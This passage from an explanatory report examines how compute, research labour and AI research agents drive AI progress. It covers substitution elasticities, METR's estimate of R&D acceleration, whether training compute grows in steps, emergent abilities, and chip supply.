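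The Chicago group classified improvements by reviewing how the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek models had changed, then tested a few on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three compute-independent improvements (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention) together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. The group classes the Transformer as compute-dependent and cites gains of 10- to 50-fold for it at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. He concludes that export controls will slow the discovery of major advances, though smaller improvements will continue.

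Critics soon pointed out that the experiments hardly tested this claim. The only compute-dependent improvement in the experiments was multi-query attention, which showed no gain. But the Chicago group measured pretraining loss, which multi-query attention was never meant to reduce. The technique saves memory when a model writes text, by letting several parts of the attention mechanism share the numbers they store for each token. A short calculation is enough to find how much memory this saves in a large model, without a large experiment.

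The Transformer doesn't fit the definition either. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but researchers didn't need a large scale to notice it. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the Transformer was already far more efficient in models with a few million parameters. One critic estimated that the original experiments on the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention each took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and that the first signs of success probably came from even smaller runs. A single modern AI chip can do that much computation in a few hours.

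Whether scarce compute prevents discoveries therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Sometimes they predict them very well. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results before training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But small experiments can also mislead, as Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size shows. Their mistake made almost no difference at the scale they tested.

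The critics also accept that the most famous advances may be unusually easy to spot early, and that the methods companies now keep secret may be harder to predict from small tests. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that large companies now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most outside researchers can get. The critics seem right that great ideas can start in small experiments, but a company with few chips will still take longer to find out which of its ideas work.

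### Whether researchers can replace compute

A mathematician can prove that an algorithm is faster, as OpenAI did for the Fourier transform. AI researchers usually have no proof that a change will improve a model, so they have to train models with and without it. They often repeat the comparison at several model sizes, and they have to tune the settings for both versions to make it fair.

The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected limited compute for experiments to hold back progress even if AI systems supplied abundant research labour. But they thought these systems could get much more out of the available compute by designing better experiments, choosing more promising projects, running smaller tests, or working on things that need no large training run, such as the software that lets a model use tools. Their guesses for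 the resulting speedup ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which companies increase compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

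Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics for combining the two inputs. If compute K and labour L have equal weight, it becomes

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose a company starts with one unit of each, then increases its labour 100-fold without getting any more compute. The formula gives these results:

| Elasticity σ | Increase in research effort |
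|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could never do more than double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured research compute in the usual way, as the number of operations. When they measured it instead as the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whether the top or bottom row of the table applies therefore depends on how compute is measured.

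The results differ because they depend on whether compute is priced by the operation or by the experiment. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so many more of them per employee that compute and staff look like substitutes. But as the largest models grew, experiments at their size became more expensive relative to wages, and companies did not replace them with staff, which makes compute and staff look like complements.

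Each version has some support. The version based on the number of operations has better data. But if that version were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely.

The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments implies a ratio 27 times higher, though the definitions may differ. Both results could be wrong if the ratio changed over the years, but a constant error would not affect them, because σ depends only on how the quantities change. The problem is worse for the version based on large experiments, because the assumption makes the number of those experiments the same for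 every company and year.

Companies also can't hire people who think a hundred times faster, so their past choices are weak evidence of whether much faster or more capable AI researchers could make up for a lack of experiments. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, unless a company uses the whole saving to train larger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others a year later, calls their findings inconclusive.

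Forecasters have therefore had to choose an assumption. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute for experiments is the only input that matters:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of algorithms and E is the compute for experiments. A higher β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the rate of algorithmic progress after a delay.

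Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues, by contrast, that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than studies of other industries suggest. A formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, lies between these positions. It makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Cutting compute to a fifth would then divide the rate of progress by 5^0.45, or about 2. This is only a plausible guess for a company in DeepSeek's position.

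### Larger computers and new ideas

Compute may also affect which ideas are available. Forethought suggests thinking of algorithmic improvements as a series of pools. Each pool opens up when training runs reach a certain size, and researchers then gradually use up the ideas in it. If most improvements are scale-dependent, larger runs also make good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, so researchers could hardly miss it. The same flaws might have hidden its advantage completely at a small scale.

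This argument can lower or raise a forecast of progress with fixed compute. It lowers the forecast if past progress came partly from opening new pools, because fixed compute would stop new ones from opening. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, better algorithms would have halved the compute requirement about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the remaining progress came from the Transformer alone.

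But larger training runs may make more algorithmic improvements possible than smaller ones did. If training runs grow to 10³² FLOP before compute stops growing, researchers might find many improvements that nobody could have used at 10²⁷. Past progress at small scales would then be a poor guide to future progress. This is speculative, and researchers have measured how benefits depend on scale reasonably well for only a few changes in pretraining.

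*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a simple model of an extreme case. Researchers usually assume that capability = A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms help equally at any scale. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. In this invented example, researchers improve their algorithms for three years on the same computers, and in the fifth year they get four times the compute but have no new ideas:

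| Year | Algorithms A | Compute T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 400 | 400 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

In the alternative model, capability stalls at T², or 10,000, after the second year. The ideas from the third and fourth years seem worthless until the new computers arrive, when four times the compute gives 16 times the capability. An outside researcher who estimated algorithmic progress by dividing capability by compute would find none in years 3 and 4 and a fourfold gain in year 5, the reverse of what happened.

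The paper also gives a reason to doubt that progress would stall. Researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing for a long time, they would probably look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

There is some evidence for this. The programmers of SAT solvers wrote for the machines they had, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around the weaknesses of the H800. Byrnes's breakdown of the falling cost of matching GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, also implies that better data, learning algorithms and programs have together cut that cost by a factor of about 100 since 2019. However, some of those improvements came from companies developing much larger models, so researchers with only small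 computers might have made slower progress.

### AI systems that do research

AI agents now do part of the research, so companies can turn compute directly into research labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. This weakness matters when chips are scarce, because more efficient code for running models would free some chips for research.

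The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents now compete with experiments for the same chips. OpenAI had already said in July that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

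If agents did all the research, a compute shortage would slow progress more. In Greenblatt's formula, cutting compute to a fifth would reduce both labour and experiments to a fifth, making progress five times slower instead of about two times slower. The true effect would probably be smaller, because many agents working at once tend to duplicate each other's work.

Spending more on agents also brings diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements for longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so it is only weak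 evidence about agents in general.

METR has also examined whether AI is speeding up research across a whole company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

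The main estimate in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is more uncertain than the headline suggests. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less specialised for benchmarks than those of its competitors.

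METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But companies also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that METR overstates AI's contribution by leaving this out. If AI lets researchers test ideas faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for the tests. Taking this into account, he puts AI's share below half.

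Greenblatt's formula shows why the correction is so large. If AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles its compute, progress doubles, but AI is directly responsible for only 55% of the gain on a log scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would give 44%. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the company's incentives, so his estimate depends on Anthropic having bought it. One could also credit AI with the whole gain, since the extra experiments would have been less worthwhile without the better agents.

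A software intelligence explosion, in which AI research keeps accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff, would require much more than a doubling of the pace. Under the calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, research productivity would have to rise by at least 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results. The paper estimates the recent gain at about 9% per point, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive and on the 16 points Anthropic's models gained over the same period. The paper argues that the fourfold figure is too high, but predicts that the gain per point will rise as models improve.

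*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different model and gets a more favourable result. It distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work AI does per unit of compute, and finds that an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If agents can do more tasks but run no more efficiently, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. If they run more efficiently but can't do some of the tasks, the research can go only as fast as people do those tasks. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. But the model counts only the compute that runs the agents and assumes that compute for experiments and training never becomes the limit, so 49% is probably too high for a company that is short of chips.

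## Whether scale arrives in steps

A developer that is short of chips this year may have ten times as many in two years, when a new data centre opens. AI might therefore advance in steps, with a jump each time a much larger computer starts work and little change in between. This idea combines three claims: that the compute available to developers grows in steps, that the compute used in the largest training runs does, and that the models' abilities do. Each could be true without the others. A company might use a new data centre for thousands of small experiments instead of one large training run, and a model might suddenly master a task even though training compute had grown smoothly.

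### Bell's classes of computer

The computer engineer Gordon Bell argued in *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (2008) that a new class of computer appears about once a decade and creates a new industry. By a class he means computers in one price range with their own programming environment, network and user interface. The Next Platform's *Gordon Bell* gives a rough timeline: mainframes in the 1960s, minicomputers in the 1970s, personal computers in the 1980s, networked computing in the 1990s, cloud computing in the 2000s and smartphones in the 2010s.

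These steps depend on the smooth growth described by Moore's law, which Bell puts at a hundredfold increase in component density per decade. Manufacturers can use this growth to offer more performance at the same price, to build the largest machine possible, or to make a machine like last decade's from far fewer components. Many new classes of computer come from the third option, which makes machines cheaper. Suppose a computer costs $1 million, and the price of the same performance falls smoothly by a factor of 100 each decade. After ten years it costs $10,000, which a small office can afford, and after twenty it costs $100, which most households can afford. The number of buyers may therefore jump even though the price falls gradually.

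Hardware alone doesn't determine when a new class of computer appears. Apple and others sold personal computers for homes and classrooms from 1977, but the VisiCalc spreadsheet made the Apple II useful at work in 1979. Bell also thinks IBM held the personal computer back by a decade by choosing a processor that could address little memory. The ten-year interval between classes is also only approximate. Bell calls the LINC, a laboratory machine from 1962, the first truly personal computer, and it came fifteen years before the home models.

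Bell's theory gives little reason to expect AI training systems to grow in steps, although The Next Platform suggests that generative AI may be the new development of the 2020s. AI data centres are at the expensive end of Bell's scheme, where engineers join ordinary processors into clusters that can grow by any amount the customer's budget allows.

### Three generations of training systems

The best-known figures for steps in AI come from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) he compares large training systems built two years apart. The last column follows from his figures:

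| Year | Chips | FLOP per second, each chip | FLOP per second, whole system | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁰ | 14-fold |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 11-fold |
| 2028 (projected) | A system costing $140 billion | | 1.5 × 10²² | 14-fold |

A 14-fold increase in two years equals 3.7-fold a year, and an 11-fold increase equals 3.3-fold a year. In both completed steps, developers gained more from buying extra chips than from using faster ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of chips rose 4.2-fold and their speed 3.3-fold, so faster chips account for 46% of the step on a log scale. Their share of the step between 2024 and 2026 is 38%.

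Nesov's figures for individual models are less certain. The figure of 24,000 chips for GPT-4 comes from rumours and an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. He assumes that the chips ran for three and a half months at 40% of their capacity, and guesses from this that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and about 3 × 10²⁶ each for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5.

Nesov's 2026 estimates are lower and include a figure for every year. They put the largest pretraining runs at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the models of 2024, 6 × 10²⁶ for 2025 and 1.3 × 10²⁷ for 2026, with projections of 6 × 10²⁷ for 2027 and 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028. The increase from 2026 to 2028 is again about 15-fold. But the yearly increases from 2024 onwards are 3-, 2.2-, 4.6- and 3.3-fold, so the growth is uneven but hardly comes in steps. Nesov thinks the 2026 figure is probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but that is also a guess.

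### Smooth trends and staircases

Epoch AI describes the same growth as a smooth trend. In 2024 it estimated that the compute used to train notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010 (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6). Training compute for the top models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta grew 5- to 7-fold a year at each company, and Epoch AI summarised the recent trend as 4- to 5-fold a year. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020.

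Nesov's systems grew by only about 3.5-fold a year, but he assumes that all training runs last equally long. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have become 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the two rates gives 4.9-fold a year, so the two sets of figures agree quite well on the average growth rate. The remaining difference is whether growth comes in a step every second year.

Any series of records looks like a staircase, because a record stays level until somebody breaks it, so it is hard to judge by eye whether the whole field moves in steps. Suppose three companies each release a model every two years with 25 times the compute of their last one. If they take turns, eight months apart, the industry's record rises 2.9-fold every eight months. If they all release in the same month, it stays flat for two years and then rises 25-fold. In both cases, the average growth is 5-fold a year and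 each company's own growth follows the same pattern. Evidence that the field moves in steps must therefore show that the companies' steps coincide.

Looking at only one company's releases can make training compute seem to grow in larger steps than it does across the field. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023, a 67-fold jump. In between, Google trained PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which divides the jump into two of about eightfold each. Epoch AI projected GPT-3's compute forward to GPT-4's release date, assuming fourfold and fivefold growth a year, and got 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on either side of the estimate for GPT-4.

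Epoch AI tested whether a curve with a sudden break fits the data better than steady exponential growth. For notable models overall, it found no reliable improvement. For the ten largest models at any time, a curve with a break fitted clearly better, but the main change was a slowdown around 2018. These tests allowed for only one break, so they are weak evidence against growth that jumps every two years.

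### Whether the steps coincide

If developers scale up in steps at the same time, the most likely reason is that they buy the same chips. Most spending on AI chips goes to Nvidia, whose chips jump in speed with each generation. *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026) lists 312 trillion operations a second for the A100 (2020), 989 trillion for the H100 (2022) and 2,250 trillion for the B200 (2024), which are 3.2-fold and 2.3-fold increases.

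Performance per dollar also rises in spurts. According to Epoch AI, it grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then by roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. The change still took more than a year. By its figures, Blackwell chips made up 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, 47% in the next quarter and 79% by the end of 2025. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Much of the industry shared this step, but it was far smaller than Nesov's 11- and 14-fold increases.

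The clearest shared jump came in 2023. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold that year, as companies reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Nvidia began to ship the H100 in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year.

Data centres are the other possible source of steps, because a developer may have to wait for a building before it can use more chips. Epoch AI tracks the performance of the largest AI data centre, which rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. The record changed eight times, and Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held it. The largest single increase was twofold, and the others were 50% or less. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, was the largest in November, with the equivalent of 1.5 million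 H100s.

Single sites grow much less evenly. Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, had no working capacity in Epoch AI's record for May 10, 2025, and the equivalent of 300,000 H100s by June 23. Even so, the largest sites usually open in stages. Nesov's system for 2026 is the site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI. Epoch AI's series for Abilene, with a forecast for the last date, is as follows:

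| Date | Capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 130,000 |
| December 2025 | 250,000 |
| May 2026 | 510,000 |
| November 2026 (forecast) | 1,000,000 |

His 11-fold step therefore consists of several smaller ones over more than a year. OpenAI could still create a larger step by waiting until the whole site is finished before starting a training run, but it would have to leave the first buildings idle or use them for something else until then.

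The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that available compute arrives in steps. New chip generations and the rush of 2023 made growth uneven across the industry, and a single company's largest training run can jump in size. But the industry's largest training run grows more smoothly because companies build on different schedules, so a smooth trend of 4- to 5-fold a year is the better basis for forecasting it.

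### Longer lead times

Growth might slow even if it stays fairly smooth. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that larger investments take longer to plan and build, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing the model. Its rough estimates were as follows:

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
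| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The argument also depends on how investors behave. A company that was certain of its returns might increase its compute a thousandfold at once, but a mistake would be ruinous. Epoch AI expects investors to fund increases of about tenfold at a time, with products released at each stage to see whether they are profitable. Longer stages would therefore delay investors' approval of the next increase.

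OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would push this to around 2035. A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion, so adding a year for each tenfold increase would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI gets a five-year delay because it assumes the delays accumulate as the company grows, and this assumption affects the estimate more than the individual lead times do.

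Companies can shorten some of the delays. xAI, now SpaceXAI, built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, a job that typically took one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and investors may rely on benchmarks instead of waiting for sales. Epoch AI considered these objections and still expected a slowdown, though perhaps a milder one.

Training compute shows little sign of the predicted slowdown yet. *Trends in AI* still reports growth of 5-fold a year as of November 2026, and says companies can build data centres that use a gigawatt of power in about two years. But the original argument was mainly about a company's total stock of compute, and Epoch AI said training runs could keep growing rapidly for another year or two because developers could devote a larger share of their chips to them. The prediction can therefore hardly be tested yet.

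Other limits could have the same effect at about the same time. Training runs can't keep getting longer, because after about nine months a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. If the trend holds, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Epoch AI adds that the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute because the two companies have taken a larger share of it. Once they use most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply does.

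Nesov expects money to run out first. At the recent pace, a training system would cost about $770 billion by 2030. He thinks investors won't pay that unless AI has become far more profitable. If spending then stopped growing, compute would increase only as fast as performance per dollar, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth he expects between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years.

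One commenter on his post disputed the size of the slowdown. The commenter assumed long-run growth of 1.3-fold a year in chip production and 1.2-fold in performance for a given area of chip, which together give 1.56-fold growth a year, or a 2,000-fold increase in 17 years. The commenter also argued that chip makers would have to accept lower profits if demand weakened. Nesov answered that eliminating those profits entirely would save less than three years, since prices can fall that way only once. He was less pessimistic about the first few years in his 2026 projections, which have pretraining compute growing about 2.2-fold a year from 2028 to 2031.

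### Smooth loss and sudden success

Many people who expect AI ability to advance in steps think compute grows smoothly. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, writes of an exponential rise in compute that drives "phase transitions in AI capability". The phrase comes from physics, where water cools gradually but freezes at one temperature.

Wei, Tay and colleagues popularized the idea that abilities arrive in steps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute and 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP. On the broad exam MMLU, models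 trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much did clearly better.

Another of their examples shows that researchers can mistake a lack of compute for a flaw in design. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When GPT-3 failed a version of it, OpenAI's researchers suspected that its architecture or training objective was at fault and proposed a different kind of model. PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

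Some training and prompting techniques were also emergent. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only above about 10²³ FLOP. One method of training models to follow instructions made them worse at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP but better at 10²³. Another group soon got a similar benefit from instruction training in smaller models of a different design, so the threshold depends partly on the method. Wei and colleagues say that better data could also lower the scale at which an ability appears.

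Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to write a number with L digits, and its average loss per digit is ℓ. Its chance of getting one digit right is about e^(−ℓ). If errors in different digits are independent, the chance of getting the whole number right is

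accuracy = (e^(−ℓ))^L = e^(−Lℓ).

In this invented example, each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss, and the answer has ten digits:

| Relative compute | Loss per digit | Average digits correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 61% |

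The loss and the number of wrong digits both fall steadily. But on a test with 50 questions, the first three models would score about zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the fourth.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In a large collection of published claims, they found that over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

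Gaps in size between models can add to the appearance of a sudden jump. The largest GPT-3 model tested had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so even a gradual improvement between those sizes would look abrupt.

Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved on six emergent tasks while the usual scores stayed flat. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because emergence also occurred in multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right. They also could not tell from the loss at what scale a model would start to succeed.

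*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that some thresholds are real. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of mathematical word problems), all three models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. On the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the right answer, which avoids all-or-nothing scoring, and found the same threshold.

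Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps. The threshold was a level of loss, not a number of parameters. Models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well, at least when they shared the same design and data. An algorithm that lowers the loss should therefore let a model reach the threshold with less compute.

A model's design can also impose strict thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Changing the scoring rule can't remove that limit, though a developer can add layers without waiting for a new generation of computers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of scoring but reports abrupt changes inside small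 models.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that whether to call an ability emergent when only the strict score jumps is partly a matter of definition. The strict score is what matters to someone who needs a correct ten-digit answer. The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues is most useful to forecasters, who can sometimes predict success from finer measurements. But this works best in controlled experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that the link between compute and accuracy is much noisier when developers use different data and training methods.

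### GPT-4.5 and the models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If Nesov's guesses are right, it used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, so it is a good test of whether people notice a step. Many considered it disappointing, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

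The scaling laws would predict a modest improvement. If loss falls by 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, as Kaplan and colleagues found, a 15-fold increase lowers it by about 13%. That may take a model past the threshold on a few tasks, but there is no reason to expect a sudden improvement on all of them at once.

GPT-4.5 also had unusually strong competition. Developers had just begun to train models to reason, which for a time gave similar gains for a small fraction of the cost. The change that people noticed came from this new method, much as the rare jumps in textbook algorithms did from theirs. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

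GPT-5, released later in 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Continuing OpenAI's earlier pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP. By You's estimate, this would have occupied at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for months, while the company also needed chips for experiments and for serving users. xAI trained a larger model, Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known run as of mid-2026. Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

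GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 show that a large step in compute can pass almost unnoticed if a competitor has better methods. The extra compute may still have helped, but nobody outside the companies has compared these models with smaller ones trained in exactly the same way.

The larger models of 2026 are a less clear test. If Nesov's guess about Mythos 5 is right, its pretraining used about four times as much compute as GPT-4.5's. Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025, but METR does not attribute this to faster growth in training compute. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still describes the rise in the best scores since 2024 as linear, which is hard to reconcile with a large jump when the larger models arrived.

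The next step in compute may improve models less than earlier steps of the same size, because developers are running out of text. Nesov calculated in 2025 that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, while the datasets developers had recently disclosed contained 36 and 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text several times with little loss, but they would have to use even a 100-trillion-token dataset 14 times, and he doubts this would work well.

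## AI chips since 2023: limited by supply or by demand

Developers can keep using more compute only if manufacturers can make enough chips and someone will pay for them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that leaders of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get. If they are right, the growth of compute depends mainly on how fast factories expand. But chip sellers and buyers both have reasons to exaggerate demand, and the industry depends so heavily on investors that it could run short of money before it runs short of chips.

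### How to tell a shortage from weak demand

In a supply-constrained market, buyers at the going price want more than producers can deliver. In a demand-limited market, producers could deliver more but can't find buyers. The two conditions should look different:

| | Supply is the limit | Demand is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Rents rise, even for old chips | Sellers offer discounts |
| Orders | Customers queue and pay in advance | Customers cancel or postpone |
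| Use | Companies ration computing time | Chips stand idle |
| Factories | Plants run at full capacity | Owners cut production |

All of these signs can mislead. Customers who fear a shortage may order twice as much as they need, so the queue can overstate demand. Prices may also understate a shortage, because when a supplier holds prices down, the shortage appears as a queue instead. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, could probably charge much more than it does, but TSMC (2026) told investors in January that its pricing would remain "strategic, not opportunistic".

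Unsold stock is also ambiguous evidence of weak demand. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 of its H200 chips at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks it was probably keeping them for Chinese customers until the US government allowed the sale. AMD, a smaller rival, sold fewer of one of its AI chips than expected in the same period, so demand for a particular chip can be weak even during a general shortage.

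The computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but chips can still be in short supply if demand has grown faster.

### What goes into an AI chip

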